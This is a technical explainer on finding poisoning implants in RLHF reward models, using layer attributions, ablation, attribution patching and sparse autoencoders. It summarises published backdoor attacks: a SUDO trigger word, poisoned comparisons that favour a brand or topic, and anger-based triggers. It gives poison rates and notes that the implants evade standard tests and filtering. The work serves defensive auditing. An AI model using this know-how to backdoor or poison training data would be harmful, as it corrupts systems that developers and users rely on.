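# Inspecting reward model internals for features tied to attacker-chosen content

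## How a reward model scores text and what poisoned preference data can implant in it

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to score responses. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, that estimates how much a human judge would like the response. Reward models are a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Human annotators compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to reproduce their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, since the reward model can score far more responses than annotators could read.

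Much of the comparison data comes from hired annotators or public datasets, so outsiders can access it. Someone who controls a small part of it can poison it by adding comparisons that teach the reward model to favour a brand, for example, or to favour harmful answers whenever a secret word appears. The resulting dependence of the reward on attacker-chosen content is called an implant. The model still scores ordinary text normally and passes standard accuracy tests. An auditor who has the model's weights can instead look for the implant in the computation that produces the score, and what to look for depends on how that score is calculated.

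### The score and the loss

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called a hidden state or activation. In a text-generating model, an output layer turns hidden states into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers usually take a model already fine-tuned on good responses and add a linear layer on top that produces one number, the score, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that in models that read from left to right, this layer reads the hidden state of the last token, because only that position has access to the whole text. The score is r = w·h + b, where h is that hidden state, b is a constant and w is a vector of weights called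 the reward direction. Only the part of h that lies along w affects the score.

The training data consists of preference pairs, each a prompt with one response labelled chosen and one labelled rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, converts the two rewards into a probability that the chosen response is preferred: σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

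Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The margin between them is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If an attacker swaps the two labels, the margin becomes −1.5, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Each pair's effect on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability, so the swapped pair at first has about four and a half times the effect of the correctly labeled one. This may partly explain why small amounts of poison can have large effects, though none of the poisoning experiments below isolates this factor.

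The auditor's tools all work on hidden states. A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states that represents a property of the text, such as politeness or the mention of a drug company. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, so that a person can inspect them one at a time. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the hidden states. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the reward may not depend on it. Attribution estimates how much each component, feature or token contributed to one score. The auditor can check such an estimate directly through ablation, which means removing the component or feature, rerunning the model and measuring how much the score changes.

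### A secret word in the prompt

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a malicious annotator who wants a secret word that makes a model give harmful answers. They simulated the attack on Anthropic's public dataset of harmlessness comparisons. In some of the conversations, they ended the prompt with the trigger word SUDO and marked the more harmful response as chosen. They then trained reward models from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open language model, and tested each on about 2,200 pairs with and without the trigger. They measured accuracy as the percentage of pairs in which the safer response got the higher reward.

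| Share of data poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

The values in the columns without the trigger barely change, so a developer who runs only the usual test set would notice nothing. With the trigger, 212 poisoned conversations (the 0.5% row) were enough to push accuracy below chance. Six other trigger strings, including a single dollar sign, gave similar results, so the choice of trigger hardly matters.

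Getting the behaviour into the final language model was harder. With one pass of reinforcement learning, Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the data for the trigger to reliably produce harmful text. With two passes, 3% was enough, though the effect was weaker. An auditor inspecting a reward model could therefore find a real implant that would have done little damage in one training run but more in a longer one.

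### A favoured name, with no secret word

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) considered a different kind of attacker, such as a marketing team that wants a chatbot to praise its product unprompted. They call the person, product, organisation or topic the target entity, and tried six: Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell, each once in a positive and once in a negative light. The added preference pairs taught the reward model to rank responses that mention the entity in the wanted tone above others. These pairs made up 1% of SHP, a dataset taken from Reddit votes, and 4.6% of the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH dataset.

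Poisoning left accuracy on clean pairs at 71.8% on HH and within a tenth of a point of 72.6% on SHP. But it made the reward model more likely to score a response that mentioned the entity above the response that people had originally preferred. On HH, the entity response won 22.2% of the time under a clean reward model and 87.8% under a poisoned one. On SHP, the figure rose from 64.7% to 89.8%. The SHP baseline may have been high because a language model wrote the entity responses and the clean model gave their style higher scores. An auditor without a clean model for comparison could therefore easily overestimate the implant.

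The poisoned models responded to tone as well as to the entity's name. When both responses mentioned the entity, one in the tone the attacker wanted and one in the opposite tone, the clean models picked the attacker's preferred response about half the time and the poisoned models picked it about 92% of the time. The content that earns the bonus is therefore closer to "praise of Pfizer" than to the word "Pfizer", so a test that inserts only the name could underestimate the bonus.

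The poisoned responses closely resembled the originals, and Baumgärtner and colleagues judged that filtering the data would not catch them. The implant also carried over to the language model in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, entity and tone, after three rounds in which the model generated 32 responses per prompt and trained on the top-scoring one. Their reward model differs slightly from the standard design because it takes the score from the output for a single token, so that token's output weights serve as the reward direction.

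### A trigger with no fixed wording

Both attacks leave a string or a name to search for. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *GREAT* by using a class of inputs as the trigger, namely violent requests in angry language. They poisoned the training data with some angry sentences and tested on others that the model had never seen.

Dutta and colleagues ran most of their experiments with direct preference optimization (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues' method for training a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In a smaller set that did include a reward model, with 10% of the data poisoned, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 75.4% of violent requests with unseen angry wording, compared with 49.4% when the poison used SUDO instead. The rate on normal inputs was 22.3%. Dutta and colleagues measured all of this on text written by the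 final language model, and they also used the poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning. The results make it likely that a reward model can hold this sort of implant, but they do not show how strong the implant would be or how the model would represent it internally. Clean models probably represent anger and violence too, so finding such features would not prove to an auditor that a model had been poisoned.

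### What cancels in a comparison and what does not

Implants for named entities and for trigger words both make certain content change the scores, but the content appears in different places. A name in one response affects only that response's score, whereas a trigger in the prompt is common to both responses. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, a trigger that shifts both equally leaves the loss unchanged.

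The rows below compare two responses to a prompt, A and B, where A is better. In the second row, B mentions the target entity. In the last two rows, the prompt contains a trigger and B is the harmful response.

| Case | Reward of A | Reward of B | Margin A − B | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No implant | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Bonus of 3 for an entity that only B mentions | 2.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
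| Trigger adds 3 to both | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Trigger reverses the ranking | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

With the bonus for the entity, B wins the comparison. If the same bonus of 3 is attached to a trigger in the prompt instead, both responses receive it, and the difference between their scores is still (2.0 + 3) − (0.5 + 3) = 1.5. Rafailov and colleagues show more generally that two reward functions differing only by a term that depends on the prompt give identical preference probabilities and lead to the same optimal language model under the usual reinforcement-learning objective.

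Flipped labels therefore cannot teach the model merely to shift both scores by the same amount. On a poisoned pair with swapped labels, the loss is 1.70 whether the trigger adds 3 or 300 to both scores. Training can reduce the loss only by changing the margin, the difference between the two scores, when the trigger is present.

The trigger could make the model prefer harmful responses in at least two ways. It could add a fixed bonus to their scores. A bonus of 3 would turn a margin of 1.5 in favour of the safe response into −1.5, but would only reduce a margin of 4 to 1. Or the trigger could reverse the sign of the margin, so that 1.5 becomes −1.5 and 4 becomes −4. Rando and Tramèr's plots of the margins support the second explanation. In clean models, the margins with and without the trigger are positively correlated, and a fixed bonus would keep them so. In poisoned models the correlation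 is negative, more strongly so as the share of poison grows, and the pairs on which the model was most confident without the trigger tend to have the most negative margins with it. The accuracies are also consistent with a reversal, since reversing every margin of the 7B model with 10% poison would lower its accuracy from 74.1% to 25.9%, close to the measured 27.2%.

An additive implant is simpler to look for in the weights, because it could in principle appear as one feature that is active on praise of the entity and points along the reward direction. A preference-reversing implant need not have any such feature. In the last row of the table, the two rewards average 1.25, as in the first, so an auditor who inserted the trigger and checked only whether the average reward changed would see no effect. The auditor has to score pairs of responses and check the margin between them. Since the output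 layer is linear, the margin equals w·(h_A − h_B), and anything the trigger adds equally to both hidden states cancels. The reversal must therefore happen in the layers below, where the trigger changes how the network represents the response.

A shift shared by all responses to a prompt cancels only when those responses are compared with each other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that developers also use reward models to filter datasets, keeping the top-scoring responses across many prompts, and there the shift can affect which responses are kept. When they took scores from ordinary reward models and subtracted from each an average reward for its prompt, every ranking within a prompt stayed the same, but between 23% and 50% of the selected responses changed. Preference training neither rewards nor penalises such a shift, so flipped labels don't directly push the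 model towards one. It could still arise as a by-product, so an auditor of a data filter should not dismiss it.

### What the auditor knows and holds

The audit is easiest when the auditor knows the trigger, perhaps because an attacker confessed or testers planted it. The auditor can then build matched pairs of texts with and without the trigger and look for differences in the model's internals. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts from this position with Rando and Tramèr's 10% model and the word SUDO. More often, an auditor might have a list of suspects, such as brands whose owners have a motive, contested political topics, or odd phrases that recur in the data. Each suspect is a hypothesis to test, and if the list is long, the model will react to some of them by chance. In the hardest case, the auditor knows nothing about the trigger and has to search the model for features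 that look out of place.

Dutta and colleagues give some indication of how much this knowledge helps. They asked a language model, GPT-5.2, to pick out poisoned examples under three sets of instructions: one gave only general knowledge of such attacks, one described the emotional nature of the triggers, and one added their linguistic traits. Detection improved and false alarms fell with each step. The model had access only to text, not hidden states, so the result applies to inspecting weights only by analogy.

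The auditor's access and data also limit which methods are usable. An auditor who can only run the model can still insert a suspected phrase and compare scores. Probes, attribution, ablation and sparse autoencoders need the weights, because they read or alter hidden states. A probe for a trigger also needs examples labelled by whether they contain the trigger, so an auditor can't train one when the trigger is unknown. A sparse autoencoder must be trained on a large body of text, and it may learn no feature for a trigger that never occurs in that text.

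The original preference data helps with this last point and lets the auditor trace a suspicious feature back to the pairs that activate it. *SAFER* (2025) similarly uses sparse autoencoders on reward models to pick out individual preference pairs for correction. But people who download a reward model from a public repository may never see the preference data it was trained on.

To compare a reward model with a clean one, an auditor needs the weights of a second network, the reference model. Preferably, this is a reward model trained from the same starting point on data the auditor trusts. A developer who suspects one supplier's annotations can create one by retraining without them. An outsider may have only the public language model that the reward model started from, and the differences between those two include everything learned in reward training, legitimate or not.

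## Tracing a reward score to layers, components and features

An auditor with the weights can trace a single score to the parts of the network that produced it. This is easier in a reward model than in a text generator because the output is one number and the reward direction w is fixed. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses these properties to adapt tools made for text generators into a software library, and tests it on two public reward models. The work is a single-author preprint and some of its experiments are very small, so its definitions are more dependable than its measurements.

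### An exact split of the reward

Each layer of the network has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to it, so the last token's final hidden state is a sum:

h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Here e is the token's starting vector, a₁ and m₁ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer 1, and L is the number of layers. Substituting this into r = w·h + b gives:

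r = w·e + (w·a₁ + w·m₁) + … + (w·a_L + w·m_L) + b

Each term is one component's contribution, in units of reward. A model with 32 layers has 65 contributions plus the constant b. To explain the margin between two responses, the auditor computes the contributions for both and subtracts one set from the other, which cancels b. The split is exact if the output layer receives h directly, but most models normalise h first.

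The Reward Lens is the running total of these terms. The auditor takes the hidden state after some layer ℓ and computes w·h_ℓ + b, as if the network ended there. Doing this at every layer for both responses shows where the margin between them builds up. But the lens measures only the part of the hidden state that lies along w. If an early layer represents the mention of a drug company in some other direction, and a late layer turns that into reward, the lens will show a jump only at the late layer.

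The same algebra works for features. A sparse autoencoder approximates the hidden state as h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c, where fᵢ is feature i's activation, dᵢ is its decoder direction (the direction it adds to the hidden state) and c is a constant vector. The reward is then approximately the sum of the terms fᵢ(w·dᵢ) plus constants. A feature's reward alignment, w·dᵢ, is the reward that one unit of its activation adds. It depends only on the weights, so an auditor can rank all the autoencoder's features by it without running the model on any text. If an attacker has planted a bonus for praise of Pfizer, and the autoencoder has a feature for such praise, that feature might be near the top of the list. Nadaf proposed this analysis but did not run it.

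Reward alignment has two weaknesses. If the autoencoder reads an earlier layer, w·d covers only the feature's direct path to the output and ignores what later blocks do with it. A trigger that reverses preferences must work through those later blocks, so its feature could have an alignment of zero. Alignment also doesn't show what a direction means. Nadaf built directions for six concepts from contrasting examples and measured the cosine of each with w, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In one model, the cosine was 0.26 for confidence and 0.25 for hedging, although the two concepts are close to opposites. Their directions probably share some other property that the model rewards.

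### A three-dimensional example

Suppose a model has one layer and hidden states of three numbers, with w = (1, 2, 0) and b = 0. The last two columns of the table include a normalisation step, which divides the hidden state by its root mean square.

| Component | Output | Contribution, no normalisation | Contribution, normalised | Normalised, after removing the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
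| Attention | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| MLP | (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 1.33 | – |
| Total | (5, 1, 1) | 7 | 2.33 | 3 |

Without normalisation, the Reward Lens gives 1, then 3, then 7. A feature with decoder direction (0, 1, 0) has an alignment of 2, and the attention block writes one unit of it. Removing the MLP lowers the reward from 7 to 3, which matches its contribution of 4.

With normalisation, the root mean square of (5, 1, 1) is √(27/3) = 3, so every contribution shrinks to a third. The contributions still add up to the reward, 2.33, provided the auditor divides each one by the same 3. But removing the MLP, which has the largest positive contribution, raises the reward to 3. This is because the remaining vector, (1, 1, 1), has a root mean square of 1, so the contributions of the other two components triple.

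In a real network, later blocks take the output of earlier blocks as input, so removing one component changes what all the later ones compute. The split describes a single run accurately, but it can't be used to predict the result of a different run.

### Ablation and activation patching

To find out what a component does, the auditor has to change it and run the model again. An ablation usually sets the component's output to zero. To ablate a feature, the auditor subtracts f·d from the hidden state and leaves the rest unchanged, including the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

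In activation patching, the auditor runs the model on two texts, such as the chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair, and stores the hidden states. The auditor then reruns the model on one text, replacing a single component's output with its output from the other. Copying from the rejected response into the chosen one tests whether the component is necessary for the high score, and copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient to produce one. Dividing the change in score by the original margin between the two responses puts the result on a common scale, where 1 means that the patch removed the whole preference.

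The two responses in an ordinary preference pair differ in many ways, and *From Approximation to Emergence* advises using inputs that differ in a controlled way. For the SUDO trigger, the auditor can keep the responses fixed and replace SUDO in the prompt with a neutral word of the same number of tokens. Because the trigger reverses the margin between the safe and harmful responses, the auditor needs to run each response with and without SUDO, for four runs in total. If copying one component's output from the neutral runs into the SUDO runs restores the original margin, the trigger acts at least partly through that component.

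Both methods can mislead. If two components do the same job, removing either one may leave the reward unchanged, so the auditor should also remove them together. Setting an output to zero can also put the network into a state that no real text produces, and the change in reward may then reflect that state more than the component's role. Nadaf's library includes a check that flags patched states far from those seen on clean text.

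In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a causal test of this sort on five ordinary reward models. They computed a direction for hedging by averaging the hidden states for answers that opened with an expression of doubt, then subtracting the average for the same answers stated flatly. They then removed this direction from the hidden state just before the output layer. If p is the unit vector in this direction, h is the hidden state and w is the output layer's weight vector, the removal changes the reward by −(p·h)(w·p). Only the output layer runs after this point, so the direction's contribution to the reward equals its causal effect.

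Hedging a correct answer had lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and removing the direction reduced this penalty in all five models. The method also worked for biases about length and answer position. It worked poorly on sycophancy and on preferences for particular language models' writing styles, which a single direction did not capture. An implant that depends on a combination, such as a brand name together with a favourable tone, might be just as hard to remove this way.

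### What happened on two reward models

Nadaf tested Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, each with 32 layers and about 8 billion parameters. The pairs, about 695 per model, came from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. There were 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. In the table, depth is the fraction of the network at which the margin on the Reward Lens first reaches half its final value. The correlations compare two rankings of the 64 blocks, one by the size of their direct contribution (which Nadaf calls linear attribution) and one by the effect of patching them. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation.

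| Dimension | Skywork depth (mean ± s.d.) | ArmoRM depth (mean ± s.d.) | Skywork rank correlation | ArmoRM rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | – | – |
| Mean | – | – | −0.256 | −0.027 |

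Skywork's preferences form late on every dimension, at around layer 29. ArmoRM's preferences form earlier and vary much more from pair to pair. ArmoRM scores 19 separate objectives and weights them differently for each prompt, so it has no single reward direction. Nadaf used the plain average of the 19 directions, so the ArmoRM columns describe an approximation of the model's score.

The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in both models, on each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. The ranking is therefore of limited use in an audit, because a component that ranks high for almost every text in a clean model is not evidence of an implant. The auditor has to look for contributions that change when the suspect content appears.

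Nadaf's main conclusion is that contributions do not predict causal importance. It rests on six correlations, each from a single pair, with one pair per dimension and three per model. Nadaf describes the values as point estimates. Three of the six correlations have p-values below 0.05, and all three are negative, but the p-values treat the 64 blocks as the sample, so they do not show whether other pairs would give similar results.

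There is also a problem with the patching results. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed 5.60 units to the margin, yet patching late MLPs had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP had an effect of 30.31. Nadaf attributes the weak late effects to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for a missing late MLP. That explanation is hard to accept for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the output layer come after it. Swapping its output at the last token should move the reward by roughly 5.60, unless a change in the normalisation scale cancels the effect.

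The library's handling of response length may be the real cause. Two responses rarely have the same number of tokens, so the library copies outputs only at the token positions that both have. If the rejected response is shorter, the chosen response's last token keeps its own output, and the last MLP's outputs at other tokens cannot affect the score. Its measured effect would then be zero whatever its real role. But patching the first MLP inserts information about the wrong words at many positions, which could explain an effect nearly five times the average helpfulness margin of 6.4. The arithmetic of normalisation shows that contributions and causal effects can differ, but these correlations are weak evidence of how much they differ in practice.

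### Estimating thousands of ablations at once

Patching all 64 blocks for one pair took Nadaf about 30 minutes on a single A100 GPU. A feature dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, so an auditor needs a faster way to decide which ones to test.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every change from one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. The gradient g is the rate at which the reward changes for small changes in a hidden state. If an intervention changes that hidden state by δ, the estimated effect on the reward is g·δ. Ablating a feature means δ = −f·d, so the estimate is −f(g·d). At the last layer, with the normalisation scale held fixed, g equals w and the estimate is the feature's contribution with the sign reversed. At earlier layers, g also includes the paths through later blocks, so the method can detect a trigger feature whose w·d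 is zero. Nadaf's correlations cover only direct contributions and do not measure the accuracy of attribution patching.

The estimate assumes that the reward changes linearly as the component shrinks to zero. Integrated gradients avoids this assumption by averaging the gradient at several points along the way. Another option is to add a second-order correction, computed from how the gradient changes in the direction δ. The following table uses each method to predict how removing the MLP changes the reward in the three-dimensional example with normalisation.

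| Method | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|
| Contribution with the sign reversed | −1.33 |
| Attribution patching | +0.40 |
| Attribution patching with second-order correction | +0.64 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | +0.69 |
| Exact ablation | +0.67 |

Attribution patching gets the sign of the effect right because the gradient accounts for the normalisation. It underestimates the size of the effect because the reward rises faster once the MLP has shrunk.

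### When the estimates mislead

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with exact patching in text-generating models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another by naming the recipient. In GPT-2, a small early language model, one attention head (a sub-unit of an attention block) ranked 7th of 144 by its true effect. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so an auditor who tested only the top 20 would have missed it.

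Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to a change. Earlier corrections relied on the curvature of the changed component, which was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction uses the whole network, and it moved the missed head up to 12th. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error on the five most important heads in the same task from 19.8% to 8.4%, and to 3.5% when they split the change into five smaller steps. On a task about factual knowledge, even the five-step version only reduced the error from 53.2% to 48.7%. In one small model, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

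The same calculation gives a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate. In the three-dimensional example this is 0.24/0.40, or about 0.6. Zhang and Wang suggest treating estimates with a score above 0.3 as suspect. In one model, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged had errors that large. A high score is therefore a reason to test a component exactly rather than discard it.

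Their results for features are more encouraging. They patched about 2,500 sparse autoencoder features at each of two GPT-2 layers, and the estimated effects correlated with the exact effects at above 0.999. A single feature is usually a small part of the hidden state, which may be why the straight-line assumption works so well. But a few features with large effects can dominate the correlation, so it is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate for features with small effects.

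*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) proposes using some of a limited number of exact tests on a sample of components with estimates of every size, then adding the median error in that sample to all the unchecked estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with testing only the components with the largest estimates, in the same running time. Both approaches found the ten largest effects almost perfectly, so the correction adds little for an auditor who only wants a short list of strong features. It is more useful for judging how much of an effect might lie in untested features.

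The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the correction from the components with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings. Reusing errors measured on earlier prompts was also risky. It reduced the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions but raised it by 52% on another task in one model. Zhang and colleagues did not test features. Neither they nor Zhang and Wang tested reward models, so an auditor should check how accurate the estimates are on the model being audited.

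### Screening, then ablating

These findings suggest a procedure in two stages, in which the auditor screens every feature with estimates and then ablates a short list exactly.

1. Collect matched texts with and without the suspect content, and choose what to measure: the reward of a single response for a name bonus, or the margin for a preference-reversing trigger.
2. Run each text forward and backward once, and calculate −f(g·d) for every feature, summed over tokens. Keep the values for individual texts as well as the average, because a feature that raises some scores and lowers others can average out to zero.
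3. Make a short list of the features with the largest estimates, whether positive or negative. Add any with poor reliability scores and a random sample of the rest.
4. Ablate each of these features exactly and record the change in reward or margin. The random sample shows how far off the screening was.
5. Repeat the tests on new texts, ablate the strongest features together in case they back each other up, and ablate some unrelated but equally active features for comparison.

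The costs differ enormously. In the table, N is the number of features and S the number of points that integrated gradients uses.

| Method | Cost per text |
|---|---|
| Reward alignment w·d | None |
| Reward Lens and contributions | 1 forward pass |
| Attribution patching of ablations | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Second-order correction | About 3 times attribution patching |
| Integrated gradients, all features together | S forward and S backward passes |
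| Integrated gradients, one feature at a time | S × N forward and backward passes |
| Exact ablation | N forward passes, plus 1 for the original score |

Integrated gradients takes little compute only when it scales down all the features together, and the result then mixes each feature's own effect with its interactions with the others. Scaling components separately avoids this but removes the compute advantage over exact testing. Zhang and Wang estimate that doing so for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with 10 points per head, takes about 25 days of processor time per task.

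Nadaf's page for the *reward-lens* software (2026) lists about 5 seconds for a Reward Lens analysis of two forward passes, or 2.5 seconds per pass. At that rate, ablating each of 10,000 features on 100 texts would take a million passes, or 29 days. Ablating a shortlist of 50 would take about three and a half hours, plus perhaps a quarter of an hour for the screening. Skipping inactive features and running texts in batches would shorten both. Training the autoencoder would take another 8 to 24 hours per layer, according to the same page.

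### What each number allows an auditor to say

| Number | What the auditor can say | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alignment w·d | One unit of this feature adds this much reward by the direct path | Whether real text ever activates the feature, and what it does through later blocks |
| Reward Lens depth | By this layer, half the margin lay along w | Whether earlier layers had already settled it in another direction |
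| Contribution | This much of this score came directly from this component | What the score would be without the component |
| Attribution patching | Removing the component would probably change the reward by about this much | How large the error is |
| Exact ablation | Removing the component changes the reward by this much on these texts | Whether backups hide part of its role, and whether the altered state is realistic |
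| Patching between matched texts | This much of the difference between the texts acts through this component | Whether the same holds for other texts |

Showing that a component caused a reward score requires comparing a run with the component to a run without it, so a large contribution, which is measured in a single run, is not enough. The contribution is also assigned to whichever component wrote the reward last. In a model with a bonus for Pfizer, an early layer might detect the name, a middle layer might combine it with the favourable tone, and the last MLP might add the reward. The contribution would be assigned to the last MLP, even though it does the same job for every other kind of text.

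Ablating the last MLP could well remove the Pfizer bonus, which would make the MLP a cause of the bonus, but it might also remove much of the reward for every good answer. To tie a component to the suspect content, the auditor has to compare its effect on matched texts. If ablating a feature lowers the reward by 3 for praise of Pfizer and by 0.1 for the same praise of other drug companies, the feature's effect is specific to Pfizer. If it lowers both by 3, the feature raises the reward for praise of drug companies, or for praise in general.

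## Getting a sparse autoencoder for a reward model and checking that it preserves the reward

To rank features by reward alignment or ablate a short list of them, an auditor needs a feature dictionary that fits the suspect model's hidden states. Reward models rarely come with one, so the auditor usually has to train a dictionary or reuse one from a related model. Either can miss the part of the hidden state that carries the implant.

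### How an autoencoder learns its features

The decoder of a sparse autoencoder is the sum given earlier, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + c, and its output is the reconstruction ĥ. The number of features, M, is usually many times the length of the hidden state h. The encoder computes each activation fᵢ from h:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·(h − c) + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction that the encoder uses to detect feature i, and bᵢ is a constant that sets how easily the feature activates. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

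|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages the network from using many features at once. Without it, thousands of features could be active on every token, and individual features might have no clear meaning.

The penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose h − c is 4d, where d is one feature's unit direction. The loss is then (4 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 4 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the activation is 3.5 instead of 4. If the feature's reward alignment is 2, its apparent contribution to the reward is 7 instead of 8.

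Several variants avoid this. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty. It keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. A gated autoencoder calculates separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and penalises only the first calculation. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and leaves activations above it unchanged. TopK is the usual choice in work on reward models, but its drawback for audits is that a trigger's feature drops out of the reconstruction if k other features are more active on the same token.

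### Three ways to get a dictionary

The most direct way to get a sparse autoencoder for a reward model is to train one on the model's own hidden states. *SAFER* did this for reward models built on 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models, using states from three quarters of the way through the network and a dictionary of 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. Text about safety was scarce, so training began with 100 million tokens of general web text and then continued on the preference data. Training an autoencoder takes a moderate amount of compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report that each dictionary they trained on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on a single A100 GPU.

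The second way is to reuse a dictionary already trained on the base model, the public language model from which the reward model started. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied dictionaries from Llama Scope, a public collection for Llama-3.1-8B, to six reward models built on that family. Each dictionary had 131,072 features. This approach requires no dictionary training, but the auditor has to know the base model, and a dictionary for it has to exist. A reused dictionary also has no features for anything that reward training added. If poisoning created a new direction, it would mostly end up in the reconstruction error.

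A developer can also build the dictionary into the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their version SARM. They first train an autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model, then discard the decoder and all the layers above. A linear output layer, or scalar head, reads the reward directly from the features:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_M f_M

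Each feature contributes exactly wᵢfᵢ to the reward, with no reconstruction error and no later blocks to account for. One feature that was active on harmful advice, for example, had a negative weight. When Zhang, Shi and colleagues increased the weight of a safety feature, the rewards of safe responses rose and other rewards barely changed. The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a public test set, compared with 71.8 for a conventional 7.5-billion-parameter model from the Skywork family. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design that trains only a small reward head on selected autoencoder directions.

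SARM would make an audit easier but not trivial. Reward training freezes the encoder but still changes the layers below it. Training on poisoned data could therefore make those layers activate a feature with a positive weight whenever a trigger appears. Zhang, Shi and colleagues label features after reward training, using the texts that activate them. If none of those texts contain the trigger, the labels would still look innocent.

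| Method | Main cost | Can an auditor use it on a finished model? |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the reward model | About 12 A100 hours per layer for 500 million tokens | Yes, with the weights and suitable text |
| Borrow from the base model | No training | Yes, if a public dictionary exists |
| Build into the reward model | About 40 hours on RTX 3090 GPUs for the autoencoder and 40 on A100s for reward training | No, because it produces a different model |

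An auditor who has the preference data could train a SARM on it, and the new model might learn the same implant. That would be evidence about the data, but it would not show how the suspect model computes its reward.

### Layer, size, tokens and text

The best layer depends on what the auditor is looking for. An early layer is sensible for finding a particular string or name, which can be recognised from a few neighbouring tokens. Sun and colleagues found that features for Markdown formatting, such as the asterisks that mark bold text, were concentrated in layers 1 to 3. Preferences need more processing. In a 28-layer model, SARM scored 36.2 on RewardBench 2 with the autoencoder at layer 7, 53.6 at layer 10, 62.5 at layer 14, 64.2 at layer 21 and 62.9 at layer 28. Because SARM discards the layers above the autoencoder, these scores measure how well a truncated network can learn preferences,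 not where a full-depth reward model computes them.

Dictionary size and k mattered much less in the same experiments. The score stayed between 62.5 and 63.9 as the dictionary grew from 8 to 32 times the length of the hidden state, and between 62.0 and 62.9 as k changed from 48 to 240. But these scores are averages over ordinary preference data, so we can't tell from them whether the larger dictionaries contained features for rare content. The auditor might prefer a larger dictionary in case it does contain them, even though it takes longer to search.

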